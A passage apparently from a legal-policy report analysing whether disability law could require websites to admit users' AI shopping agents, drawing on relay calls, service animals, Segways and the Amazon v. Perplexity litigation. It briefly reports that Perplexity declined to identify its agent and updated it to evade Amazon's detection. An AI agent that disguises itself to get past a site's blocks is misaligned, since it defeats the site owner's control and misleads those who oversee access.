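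On May 21, the National Federation of the Blind (2026) sued both the Department and the Department of Health and Human Services, which had delayed a similar rule for organizations it funds, in federal court in Maryland. The Federation argues that the agencies broke the law by acting without first letting the public comment and by failing to weigh the harm to disabled people. It has asked the court to rule without a trial, and the case was still pending on November 10, according to *Title II Accessibility*, a guide for lawyers from Accessibility.com. The guide adds that the delay did not suspend the ADA's general duty, so a blind resident can still sue over an unusable government website.

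The rule may change again, as Nakata reports that the Department still plans, in its August 2026 agenda, to reconsider whether parts of it could be less burdensome. But even if the Federation wins and the original deadlines return, the rule will do little for AI agents, because it covers how governments build their pages, not which software they allow to access them.

### Compatibility and blocking

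Disability law has dealt almost entirely with websites whose pages are incompatible with assistive technology, such as those with unlabeled buttons, rather than websites that refuse some of the software customers use. A website can have either fault without the other, so an online shop can label every button, meet every WCAG criterion and still block all AI agents.

Legislators had no need to forbid websites from refusing screen readers, because site owners were not doing so. A site ordinarily cannot tell that a visitor is using a screen reader, so it has had little opportunity to refuse one. The Federation's complaint describes unlabeled icons, pictures without descriptions and pages with no landmarks to help a user move around, all mistakes that better code would fix.

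The main exception is the human-verification test, which blocks some visitors. hCaptcha, a widely used service, offers blind users an "accessibility cookie", a file in the browser that lets them skip the visual puzzle. The National Federation of the Blind (2026) passed a resolution at its July convention demanding that hCaptcha drop the cookie. It complained that getting the cookie requires email registration and codes sent by text message, that privacy settings often block it, and that users have to repeat the process when it expires.

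The resolution recommends proof-of-work systems instead, which make the visitor's computer solve a small calculation in the background before it can enter. The calculation does not check for a person, so an AI agent running in a browser could pass it too. One session takes almost no computing power, but the reseller with 500 sessions would have to run 500 calculations. The remedy the Federation wants for blind users would stop many sites from using puzzles to keep agents out, although the Federation was not asking for agents to be admitted.

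### The rules nearest to a ban on blocking

A few rules do address interference with a user's software. The closest in wording comes from the standards under Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which apply to technology that US federal agencies buy, build or use. Under them, software "shall not disrupt platform features" that the platform's documentation defines as accessibility features. For example, an agency's program may not switch off a high-contrast setting in the operating system.

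This protects features of a platform, so it would not normally cover an agent that a user adds. If Apple or Microsoft built an agent into its operating system and documented it as an accessibility feature, the argument for covering it would be stronger. But the standards exempt web applications that have no access to the platform's accessibility services, if those applications conform to WCAG 2.0. The standards also do not bind private shops.

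The European standard EN 301 549 has nearly the same rule. In the 2021 version, software with a user interface "shall not disrupt those documented accessibility features" unless the user asks it to. The exception leaves the decision to the user, which supports the analogy between AI agents and assistive technology. But the rule is in the chapter on software other than web pages, so it does not apply to an ordinary shopping site.

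The European Accessibility Act has applied to online shops since June 28, 2025. Another dispute about compatibility followed within days, when two French associations of blind and visually impaired people and their supporters told four major retailers that their websites or apps were inaccessible, as Egan, Komsitsky and colleagues report on Seyfarth's blog.

WCAG 2.2, published in 2023, is more relevant to agents that log in. Under its criterion on accessible authentication, a site may not make users pass a "cognitive function test", such as remembering a password or solving a puzzle, unless it gives them another way or some help. Such help includes "support for password entry by password managers". A password manager is mainstream software that acts for the user by filling in the user's own credentials. A site that blocked password managers and offered no alternative would fail the criterion.

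WCAG therefore protects a program that does part of a task for its user, whether or not the user has a disability. This supports the claim that user-directed agents deserve similar treatment. However, a password manager only fills in the login fields, while an agent goes on to use the account. The criterion also allows tests that ask users to recognize objects, such as picking out traffic lights. The Title II rule adopts WCAG 2.1, which does not contain this criterion, so governments will not have to meet it even after the new deadlines.

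The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, is the only one of these texts that mentions intermediaries for disabled people. Article 9 tells states to provide "live assistance and intermediaries", including guides, readers and sign-language interpreters. This passage is about access to buildings and other public facilities, and "live" suggests a human helper, though a defender of agents could argue that software now does some of a reader's work. The article covers the internet separately, telling states to promote access to new technologies. The convention places these duties on governments, and the United States signed it in 2009 but has never ratified it.

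### The Kindle dispute and the right to get past a lock

The closest historical case of a company switching off helpful software began in February 2009, when Amazon released the Kindle 2, an e-reader that could read books aloud in a synthetic voice. The Authors Guild objected that audio rights were separate and that Amazon had not bought them. Amazon maintained that the feature was legal, but within weeks it agreed to let rights holders turn it off for individual titles.

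Disability organizations formed the Reading Rights Coalition and picketed the Guild's New York office that April. The Guild said it did not want to shut out blind readers and proposed a special arrangement for them. The coalition wanted the voice left on for everybody. It objected that under the Guild's proposal, disabled people would have to register and prove their disabilities, or pay extra, to hear a book they had bought like anyone else.

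No court decided whether reading aloud infringed copyright. The dispute is still relevant because the Kindle, like Muse, was a mainstream product that also helped disabled people. The coalition's position shows why advocates for disabled people might prefer a general right for all users to an exception that only disabled people can claim. But mainstream products can also lack features that disabled people need. The Kindle 2 read books aloud but not its own menus, so a blind reader could not choose a book without help. In June 2009, the National Federation of the Blind and others sued Arizona State University over a plan to use another Kindle model for textbooks, and the parties settled the following January.

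US copyright law now lets some readers bypass e-book locks that block assistive software. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 generally forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. One exemption covers e-books with locks that prevent reading aloud or "interfere with screen readers or other applications or assistive technologies".

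The exemption covers readers who are blind, who have a visual, perceptual or reading disability that prevents ordinary reading, or who have a physical disability that prevents them from holding a book or moving their eyes normally. The reader must have acquired the copy lawfully, and the rights holder must receive the market price of an ordinary copy. Certain organizations that serve these readers can also use the exemption. Before 2012, its wording did not limit it to disabled readers, but it applied only when every e-book edition of the work was locked. The current version took effect in October 2024 and lasts for three years.

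The phrase "other applications" could include an AI program that reads a digitally locked novel aloud to a blind person. The exemption excuses the reader for breaking the lock, but publishers may still install locks. It also does not legalize the sale of tools for breaking them, so a reader without technical skill may get little from it. A similar rule for websites would let the blind shopper's agent bypass a block without penalty, but the shop could still strengthen the block.

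### The blind shopper's claim

No court appears to have ruled on whether the ADA requires a website to admit a disabled person's AI agent, and no pending lawsuit on the question is known as of early December 2026. The outcome of such a case can only be inferred from existing rules.

Suppose a shoe company has physical stores and a website. Its terms ban all AI agents, and its security system blocks them. A blind shopper who can't pay because the payment button is unlabeled sues for a reasonable modification that would let one agent use the shopper's account.

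The company's physical stores greatly strengthen the argument that the law covers its website, because some courts require a connection to a physical place. If the company sold only online, a court in Pennsylvania would probably dismiss the case, as one did in the case against GoDaddy.

A shopper who sues has to show a genuine prospect of being harmed again. Nakata describes a New York case from August 2026 in which a blind man lost because the court found that he was testing websites for compliance and did not intend to return to buy. He had said he wanted Brazilian leather, which the shop had never stocked. A shopper who has already put an item in the basket has an easier case.

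Before suing, the shopper should ask the company for permission to use the AI agent. In November 2025, a court rejected a claim for auxiliary aids by a blind customer who wanted digital tags on Lululemon's clothes. Huynh writes on Seyfarth's blog that the claim failed partly because the complaint did not allege that she had told the staff about her disability or asked for help. The lack of any regulation on AI agents should not defeat the shopper's claim. Vu and Egan cite a 2021 case in which a court let a claim for reasonable modification go ahead although no regulation specified the height of hotel beds, which was the issue in dispute.

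The shopper has to show that the exception is necessary for access to the company's goods. This is plausible while the button is unlabeled, because the agent can identify it and the screen reader cannot. The company's best defense is to label the button, so that the screen reader works and the shopper no longer needs an exception for the agent. The shopper would then have a usable checkout, but the case would set no precedent for agents.

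Some states encourage businesses to fix their sites promptly after a complaint. A Missouri law in force since August 2026 lets a resident business sue over abusive web-accessibility lawsuits, and courts presume a lawsuit is abusive if the business took substantial steps in good faith to fix the problem within 90 days of written notice. The defense is weaker when a business's site has hundreds of faults that it fixes slowly, or when each redesign breaks the checkout again.

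The company might instead offer to take orders by phone. Title III lets it choose among aids that work, and Huynh maintains that prompt help from staff is still a lawful way to serve blind customers in a store. But the help must protect the customer's privacy and independence, and a phone line that closes at five is a poor substitute for a website that takes orders at any hour. A recent ruling on government services also weakens the case for relying on human help. In October 2026, a federal court held that California's vote-by-mail program violated the ADA by forcing blind voters and others with print disabilities to rely on other people to return their ballots (Maccarone, 2026, *Federal Court Rules California Vote-by-Mail Program Discriminates Against Class of Voters*). A court might not extend that reasoning to a shop, though, because purchases, unlike votes, are not secret.

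The company can object that an exception for the shopper's agent is unreasonable because it cannot tell that agent from thousands of others. It could mark the shopper's account, but that would work only if the agent identified itself reliably. The company might also worry about customers who falsely claim to be blind. The ADA rules on accessible seating offer one way to handle this. A ticket seller may not demand a doctor's note, but it may ask whether the buyer needs the seat because of a disability and may investigate if it has good reason to suspect fraud. If the law requires the exception, the company may not charge the shopper for it, even if it sells access to other agents.

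The fundamental alteration defense looks weak for a shoe shop, because the company sells the same shoes at the same price whether a person or an agent places the order. The company might object that an agent skips advertisements and suggested products, but a blind customer with a good screen reader can skip most of them too. The defense would be stronger for an online exam or a dating service, because these are partly meant for the user to do in person rather than through a substitute.

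The company's safety argument would be stronger if the agent ran on its maker's servers and could see the shopper's address and order history. The company would have to show an actual risk from this access and explain why a narrower rule, such as requiring the agent to identify itself, would not be enough. A bank could do this more easily than a shoe shop, because a mistaken transfer is harder to reverse than an order for the wrong size. The bank could also point to an approved channel for outside software. But if that channel does not allow payments, as at Schwab, it lets a blind client do only part of what other clients can do.

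On these facts, the blind shopper has a credible claim to use the agent while the button stays broken, but probably loses it once the company fixes the button. The user whose illness causes exhaustion within minutes may be unable to finish a checkout even if every button is correctly labeled, so the company cannot end that case by improving its code. It is easier to prove that this user needs an agent than that the blind shopper does, but harder to show that the modification is reasonable, because nobody would be watching if the agent ordered ten pairs by mistake. The company could offer to take the order by phone, although someone with that illness may be too exhausted to finish the call.

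## Older cases of access through an aid: relay calls, service animals and mobility devices

No court appears to have ruled on a disabled customer's AI agent, but US businesses have long had to serve people who use some other aid or helper. A shop has to take a deaf customer's call through an operator and let in a guide dog and, in most cases, a Segway. Regulators wrote a specific rule for each, settling questions that the general duty of reasonable modification leaves open, such as what staff may ask and when they may refuse. Some people abused the rules, and regulators then tightened several of them.

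### Relay calls

A deaf person can phone a shop through a telecommunications relay service. The caller types, and an operator (officially a communications assistant) reads the words aloud to the shop and types back what the employee says. Callers originally needed a text telephone on an ordinary phone line. Internet Protocol (IP) Relay later let them type over the internet, and Video Relay Service lets them sign to an operator on camera. Callers pay nothing. Phone companies pay into a national fund for the service and generally pass the cost on to their customers.

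The regulations in eCFR require a business to respond to relay calls "in the same manner that it responds to other telephone calls", and any automated phone menu must work for relay callers too. The Justice Department banned businesses from refusing relay calls in 2010, after state agencies and advocates complained that many calls failed because employees or phone systems did not take them, according to the Department's explanation in Corada's *28 CFR Part 36 Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability*. A human-verification test that an aid cannot get past would be the online counterpart of a phone menu that cuts off relay callers.

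Some businesses have worried that a relay operator is a third person in a private conversation. The National Association of the Deaf (2020), an advocacy group, says a business may not demand a third-party authorization form before taking a relay call. Amazon's complaint that Muse is "an undisclosed third party" is a similar objection. If Muse were like a relay operator, Amazon could not refuse it merely because another company's service comes between Amazon and the customer.

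But relay operators work under strict rules, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) described in the Federal Register (2006). They must relay the conversation word for word unless the caller asks for a summary, and they may not refuse calls, alter or disclose what people say, or keep records of it. The FCC wanted deaf people to be able to have any phone conversation that a hearing person could, and to have it in confidence.

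A relay operator who thinks the shoes a caller is buying are overpriced says nothing. An AI agent may choose the shoes itself, and its maker may keep a record of the session. The relay rule is therefore good evidence that a company's employee can pass messages between a customer and a shop without becoming a party to the purchase, but much weaker evidence about an intermediary that makes decisions.

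### How fraudsters used relay

The operators' neutrality also made relay useful to thieves. A call from a text telephone reached the operator with a phone number attached, but an IP Relay call carried no identifying information. In the usual scheme, someone outside the United States ordered goods that were easy to resell from an American business, paid with a stolen card and had the goods shipped abroad. The FCC listed some signs of such a call, such as a caller who offered several card numbers, knew little about the product or never haggled over the price. Operators had to read the order aloud even if they noticed these signs.

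In 2006, the FCC asked the public whether relay operators should be allowed to end suspicious calls or warn the merchant. It recognized that this would be in tension with the operator's role as an invisible conduit, since deaf callers might have to convince an operator that their purchases were honest. AI agents have no duty to carry out every request. A maker can train its agent to refuse to use a stolen card. This makes the agent less like a relay operator but safer for the shop.

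In 2008, the FCC decided to require each user of IP Relay or video relay to register with a provider and get a ten-digit number from it. Providers had to verify the user's name and address, for instance by mailing a postcard or checking identification on camera. Users also had to certify that they had a hearing or speech disability. Consumer groups feared that deaf people would lose service during the change, so at their request the FCC let new users make calls while providers were still verifying their information.

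Fraudsters used this grace period too, and some unverified users kept making calls for long stretches. In June 2012, the FCC ended the grace period for everything except emergency calls (Federal Register, 2012). Consumer groups did not oppose this but asked for guaranteed verification within 72 hours. The FCC declined to set a limit, so a deaf person signing up for the first time had to wait as long as the provider took.

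Registration also depended on companies that earned money from every call. In March 2012, the government joined a lawsuit against AT&T by Constance Lyttle, a former AT&T relay operator. The relay fund paid about $1.30 a minute, and calls from fraudulent foreign users made up as much as 95 percent of AT&T's relay call volume, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Lawsuit Against AT&T in Telecommunications Relay Services Fraud Case*.

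AT&T at first tried to verify new users by mailing them postcards, but this worked for only a fraction of them. According to the complaint, quoted in Econlib (2012), a manager warned that traffic would fall because "fraud will go to zero (at least temporarily)" and AT&T had not registered enough real customers to make up for it. The company then switched to a system that only checked whether an address existed in the United States. Registrations rose from about two a day to between 40 and 100, some under names such as "jhgfajhs", according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *AT&T to Pay $3.5 Million to Settle False Claims Act Case*.

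An AT&T spokesman responded that FCC rules required the company to complete all calls by customers who identified themselves as disabled (Associated Press, 2012). Operators did have that duty during a call, but the government was objecting to whom AT&T had registered and billed for. A federal court refused to dismiss the case that December. In 2013, AT&T paid $18.25 million to settle an FCC investigation and another $3.5 million to settle the lawsuit. By then the government alleged that up to 80 percent of the calls were ineligible, down from 95 percent, and no court ever decided the figure. AT&T denied wrongdoing. Lyttle said that the company had fired her for trying to stop the con artists (Associated Press, *AT&T pays $3.5M to settle Pa. woman's lawsuit*, 2013).

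Relay companies other than AT&T also got into trouble. When Sorenson settled a billing investigation for $15.75 million, the FCC (2013) reported that it had reached more than $55 million in relay settlements over three years. The FCC later built a central database of video relay users and extended it to captioned phone calls in 2019. It also banned rewards for signing up to captioned calls, according to the Benton Institute's *Misuse of Internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service*.

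The maker of a shopping agent could face the same temptation as AT&T if it took a commission on each purchase. A site operator that relied on the maker to vouch for the agent's users would want some penalty for vouching carelessly.

### Service animals

The rule for service animals relies heavily on staff being able to see the dog. Under the ADA, a service animal is a dog trained to do work or perform tasks for a disabled person. A dog that provides comfort just by being there does not count. Businesses must admit service dogs wherever customers may go, and may also have to admit a trained miniature horse, depending on its size, its behavior and the safety of the premises.

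Staff may ask two questions: whether the customer needs the animal because of a disability, and what work or task it is trained to do. They generally may not ask either question if the answer is obvious, as when a dog is guiding a blind person. They may not ask about the disability itself or demand documentation.

The business can have the dog removed if the dog is not housebroken, or if it is out of control and the handler does not take effective action. The business must then offer to serve the customer without the dog. It may not charge extra for admitting the dog, even if other customers pay a pet fee, but it can charge for damage the dog does if it normally charges customers for damage they cause.

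A service dog must be on a leash unless the handler's disability prevents this or the leash would interfere with the dog's work. The handler must then control the dog some other way, such as by voice. A similar rule for AI agents could let disabled users supervise their agents in whatever way they can, but it would not help users who cannot supervise at all.

Guide dogs also show that the law protects some aids that don't always obey their users. Trainers teach them to disobey an order to cross the road when a car is coming. A dog that does this makes an important decision, but it is deciding how to get its handler safely to the shop, while a shopping agent may decide what to buy there.

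People can easily lie when they answer the two questions, and nobody knows how many do. Many states have made it an offense to pass off a pet as a service animal. But the shop can remove a dog that barks at customers without finding out whether its owner lied, so the rule tolerates some fraud as long as the animal behaves.

Airlines had stricter paperwork but more trouble. They come under a different law, the Air Carrier Access Act, and until 2021 they also had to accept emotional support animals, which needed no training in specific tasks. Airlines could demand a letter from a mental health professional, but websites sold such letters, and passengers with one were exempt from the pet fee. In January 2018, United Airlines turned away a passenger who had brought a peacock to Newark airport as an emotional support animal.

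In December 2020, the Department of Transportation narrowed the airline rule to dogs trained to do work or perform tasks for a disabled person. Airlines could now treat emotional support animals as pets. They could also require passengers to sign a federal form about a service dog's health, training and behavior, with a warning that lying on it is a crime. Airlines could not exclude dogs by breed.

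It is hard to say how much of the earlier growth in support animals was fraud, because a person with severe anxiety and a person avoiding a fee could hold the same kind of letter. The Department solved the problem largely by dropping the category, so people who did depend on an untrained animal also lost their right. Blind users of AI agents could lose protection in a similar way if lawmakers first protected all agents and then cut the protection back after widespread abuse.

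### Segways and Disneyland

The rules on mobility devices distinguish products made for disabled people from general products that disabled people also use. The text that ILRU reproduces defines a wheelchair as a device "designed primarily for use by an individual with a mobility disability". Businesses must admit wheelchairs wherever the public may go. Segways and golf carts count as "other power-driven mobility devices". A business must also admit these if a disabled person needs one to get around, unless it can show that a particular type of device cannot meet legitimate safety requirements.

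An AI agent made for everyone is more like a Segway than a wheelchair. The Segway rule shows that US law can protect a disabled person's use of a mainstream product, though less strongly than it protects a specialized one.

Staff may ask a Segway rider for "credible assurance" that the device is for a disability. A state-issued disability parking placard is enough, and the rider's word is also enough unless staff see the rider do something that contradicts it. Someone who doesn't need the device could lie, but has little reason to, since they could walk into the shop anyway.

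To decide whether a type of device is safe, a business considers factors like its size, weight and speed, how crowded the premises are, and whether restrictions would make it safe enough. As elsewhere under the ADA, its safety rules cannot be based on speculation.

The best-known dispute over these devices began when Tina Baughman, who has a form of muscular dystrophy, asked to ride a Segway around Disneyland on a visit for her daughter's eighth birthday. Disney refused because it allowed wheelchairs and motorized scooters but no two-wheeled vehicles. Baughman had difficulty getting up from a seat, and with a scooter she would have had to do so many times a day, in pain. She sued in 2007.

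A federal trial court ruled for Disney. Baughman had told courts in three earlier lawsuits that she relied on a wheelchair or scooter, so she could not now deny being able to use one. Disney argued that a Segway was not "necessary", because she could visit the park without it.

Chief Judge Kozinski rejected this definition of the word on appeal in *Baughman v. Walt Disney World Company* (2012). Under Disney's reading, he wrote, a courthouse would not need a ramp, because a paraplegic can drag himself up the steps. The ADA guarantees "full and equal enjoyment", so a business must take reasonable steps to give disabled customers an experience like everyone else's. What is reasonable also changes with technology. Allowing only unpowered wheelchairs might once have been enough for a theme park, but motorized ones had since become cheaper, safer and more reliable.

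*Baughman* helps a disabled customer who wants to use an AI agent. The blind shopper's claim looked likely to fail once the company labeled the payment button. Under *Baughman*, the shopper could reply that even a working screen reader makes shopping much slower than it is for sighted customers. A court might not be persuaded, because a slow checkout is a milder problem than the pain a scooter would have caused Baughman, which Disney had not disputed. The situation of the user whose illness causes exhaustion within minutes is closer to hers. The decision binds federal courts only in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states.

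The appeals court left Disney free to exclude Segways if it could prove that they were unsafe. Disney soon proved this in a California state court, where Baughman's claims under state law were pending. Its chief safety officer testified that a Segway could tip over quickly if the rider made a sudden movement or its computer failed. Baughman answered only that she had never had an accident on hers. Courthouse News reported that a state appeals court ruled for Disney because she had offered no expert evidence of her own.

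Baughman had pointed out that Disney was Segway's biggest customer, but this did not persuade the judges, because Disney's employees rode Segways away from guests and its Segway tours were constantly supervised. By the same reasoning, Amazon could run its own shopping agent and still argue that outside agents are unsafe, if it could show a relevant difference between them.

In 2012, a federal appeals court in Atlanta approved a class-action settlement that let Disney keep its ban on Segways while it developed a four-wheeled vehicle that disabled guests could ride standing up. A website might similarly offer disabled customers its own agent instead of admitting theirs. This would work reasonably well for one purchase, but a customer who shops at 20 sites would have to learn 20 agents, each made by the seller.

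### Disney's queues

Disney's Guest Assistance Card often let disabled visitors and their companions onto rides without the usual wait. In May 2013, the New York Post reported that wealthy families were skipping the lines by hiring disabled guides for about $130 an hour.

That October, Disney replaced the card with the Disability Access Service, which gave visitors a return time based on the length of the line and let them wait elsewhere. Families of autistic visitors sued because some of those visitors could not tolerate any form of waiting. A federal court ruled for Disney in 2020, and an appeals court upheld the decision two years later. In 2024, Disney restricted the service mainly to people with developmental disabilities such as autism.

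The hired guides were disabled, so requiring a doctor's note would not have stopped them. People abused the card because it was worth more than an ordinary place in line. Return times removed most of that advantage, which hurt the visitors who had needed it. A rule protecting agents would be abused in the same way if it let them ignore a limit of two pairs per customer, because resellers would pay disabled people for the use of their accounts. Those account holders would have much less to sell if the rule gave an agent only what the customer could have got by ordering manually.

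### Choices for a rule on agents

Lawmakers could protect agents according to who uses them, what kind of software they are or how they behave. Relay registration takes the first approach, basing eligibility on who the user is. A similar system for agents would cover the blind shopper and exclude the watching shopper, but it would make blind people disclose a disability that their screen readers do not reveal. It would also not control how eligible people use their agents. The FCC found that people were using video relay as a free interpreter for conversations that did not need a telephone.

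The wheelchair rule grants access based on the device. The equivalent for agents would be an official list of approved ones, which would be simple for sites to use. But a wheelchair stays the same after it leaves the factory, while an agent's maker can replace its model overnight, so someone would have to keep testing the agents on the list.

A rule based on conduct, like the one for removing a disruptive dog, would avoid questions about disability and could cover both shoppers. Its weakness is that staff can lead a growling dog outside before it bites, but 500 agents could buy up the sale stock before anyone at the shop noticed.

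The older rules also differ in how much proof they demand and who checks it.

| Aid | What the user provides | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Service dog in a shop | Answers to two questions | Shop staff |
| Segway in a shop | A parking placard or the user's word | Shop staff |
| Service dog on a plane, since 2021 | A signed federal form, if the airline wants one | The airline |
| IP Relay, since 2012 | A name and address, plus a statement that the user has a disability | The relay provider, before the first ordinary call |

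A shop can be lenient partly because its staff can see the customer and the dog. A merchant can't see the customer over the phone or through a website, so a rule based on the user's word alone would probably work worse for agents than it does for Segways. With relay calls, the provider does the checking instead, and the merchant never handles proof of disability. If agents followed this model, the agent's maker would do the checking and would have the same conflict of interest that AT&T had.

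Phone customers paid for the fraudulent relay minutes, and merchants lost goods. The fraud also harmed deaf people, because businesses that had been cheated began to reject genuine relay calls, as the FCC acknowledged in 2012. Merchants had to answer relay calls like other calls, but they never had to accept a bad card, and the FCC had advised them to make sure that card details were legitimate. Websites could likewise be required to admit agents and still run their usual payment checks. The rule on damage by service dogs would support charging users for harm their agents cause, although a user can watch a dog more easily than a program running in Meta's cloud.

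These precedents help least with scale. A guide dog takes months to train, and a person can ride only one Segway at a time. Even relay, which was free and anonymous for the caller, needed a human operator for every conversation. At $1.30 a minute, 500 simultaneous calls would have occupied 500 operators and cost the fund $650 a minute. The reseller can start 500 copies of an agent without hiring or training anyone. A rule for agents would have to impose the kind of limit that physical aids already have, perhaps by capping how many sessions each customer can run at once.

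## Who is accessing the site: the user or the agent's maker

When a relay operator reads out a deaf caller's order, the shop is still dealing with the caller. *Amazon v. Perplexity* is about whether the same is true of a shopping agent. Amazon argued that Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, was entering its store without permission. Perplexity answered that only its users were entering the store. An appeals court sided with Perplexity in August 2026, providing the best legal support so far for the premise that a user-directed agent's access is the user's own. But the ruling depends partly on where Perplexity's software runs, and it does not require any site to let an agent in.

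### How Comet shops

The appeals court found the clearest description of Comet in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties group, filed the brief in support of Perplexity with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and three other organizations.

Comet has three parts. An ordinary browser runs on the user's computer. The browser includes an optional AI feature, the Assistant, which can click and type on a page. Perplexity's servers run the AI systems that determine the Assistant's next action.

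Suppose the watching shopper asks the Assistant to find black running shoes on Amazon. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it, as any browser would. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers with the shopper's request. The servers send back an instruction, such as typing "black running shoes" in the search box. The Assistant carries it out in the browser, the browser sends the search to Amazon, and the cycle repeats with the new page.

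According to EFF, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, and the shopper's password stays on the shopper's device. After the shopper logs in, Amazon gives the browser a cookie that identifies the shopper on later visits, and Comet stores it as Chrome and Firefox do. Perplexity does receive information about what is on the screen, which can include past orders if the shopper opens that page or tells the Assistant to.

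Comet therefore falls between a conventional screen reader, which takes no instructions from its maker's servers, and Muse, where the user's computer never contacts the shop.

### The course of the lawsuit

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome in the store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognize it. After Amazon found a way to detect the Assistant, Perplexity released an update that evaded detection, according to a brief by the News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' group that supported Amazon. On October 31, 2025, Amazon's lawyer Kaba accused Perplexity of covertly intruding into the store and told it to stop in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025).

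Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against accessing computers without authorization, and under California's counterpart. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case is pending. It barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Chesney saw "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the law by continuing after Amazon's letter and by sending private user data to its own servers. Sheridan and colleagues note that the order never took effect because the appeals court put it on hold.

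The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard the case in June. According to a Reuters report on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, and said much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. On August 4, the three judges vacated the injunction.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

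Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, the latest known filing as of early December 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon relies in the complaint on contract law rather than hacking law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon could prove that Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon's directly, the August ruling would lose much of its factual basis.

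### Why the appeals court sided with Perplexity

According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or beyond what it was authorized to do, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The judges stopped at the first element. They took "access" to mean entering a computer system, so they had to decide who had entered Amazon's.

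The Ninth Circuit first found that Perplexity's servers did not communicate with Amazon's. It also found that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's computers by using the Assistant as its tool. It concluded that the user enters them with the Assistant's help, as described in Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", according to the opinion quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026).

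Calling the Assistant a tool does not by itself settle whose tool it is. A hacker who takes over a stranger's laptop and uses it to break into a bank never connects to the bank directly either, yet it would be strange to deny that the hacker accessed the bank's system. The shopper's laptop is different because the shopper asked for the task. The court's argument must therefore depend heavily on the user's direction, as well as on the path the data takes.

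The judges acknowledged that the Assistant also depends on Perplexity. It relies on "direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction*. EFF explains in a comment on the ruling that the court did not think the servers' instructions gave Perplexity enough control to count as the one accessing the site.

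The court also reasoned that the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for private lawsuits, so judges resolve doubts about its meaning in the defendant's favor. If Perplexity were accessing Amazon's site illegally, its users might be committing a crime by helping it. Finally, the court thought an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

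The court's reasoning applies whether or not the shopper is disabled, but it covers only who accesses the site. If the Assistant picks a pair of shoes that the shopper never looked at, the shopper has still accessed Amazon in the court's sense, even though Perplexity's model chose the shoes. The ruling does not address the objection that an agent differs from a screen reader because it decides what to do.

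The court's treatment of the California law is less convincing. That law defines access more broadly, to include instructing a computer or causing input to it. Perplexity's servers arguably cause input to Amazon's computers through the shopper's browser. The judges replied that the law still concerns "the person accessing or causing the access", and that this was the user. It is not obvious why the user and Perplexity couldn't both be causing the access.

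### *Power Ventures* and agents in the cloud

Judge Chesney had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the same appeals court decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's updates from several social networks on one page. With its users' permission, it took data from their Facebook accounts and used the accounts to send messages promoting itself. The court held it liable under the CFAA for continuing after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter, even though its users had consented.

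Comet's users had consented too, and Amazon had also sent a letter. According to Ropes & Gray, the judges distinguished the older case as mainly about authorization. The earlier court had assumed, without much analysis, that Power Ventures itself accessed Facebook's servers. The judges found a closer parallel in *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), in which a browser extension collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer. Unlike that extension, the Assistant clicks and buys, but in both cases the software maker's servers had no direct contact with the website.

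The August ruling therefore did not decide whether a customer may authorize a company to enter the customer's account against the site's wishes. *Power Ventures* still stands, and it weakens the legal position of any agent maker that contacts the site directly. Meta appears to do this with Muse, because Muse's browser runs on Meta's infrastructure. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises agent makers to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their users visit. If two shoppers typed the same request and watched the same purchase, one using Comet and the other using Muse, only Meta would be at serious risk under the CFAA.

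Meta could cite the *Cablevision* case, a comparison drawn by Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on the ruling alongside McCarthy. The company in that case recorded television programs for customers on its own equipment, and the court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. By that reasoning, a shopper who uses a browser in Meta's data center is still the one visiting Amazon. But *Cablevision* was about copyright, so a court applying the CFAA would not have to follow it.

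Judge Tung's key analogy fits Muse better than Comet, since a Comet user's password never leaves the user's device. Amazon complains that Muse seems to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because they go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them. Even if Meta is right, its customers have entrusted their passwords to a system that Meta built and runs.

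The comparison with assistive technology should not depend much on whose machine makes the connection. A business must treat a relay call as the deaf customer's own, even though the relay company's operator places it. The location of an agent's browser matters more for security, because a break-in at Meta could expose many more customers than a break-in on one shopper's laptop.

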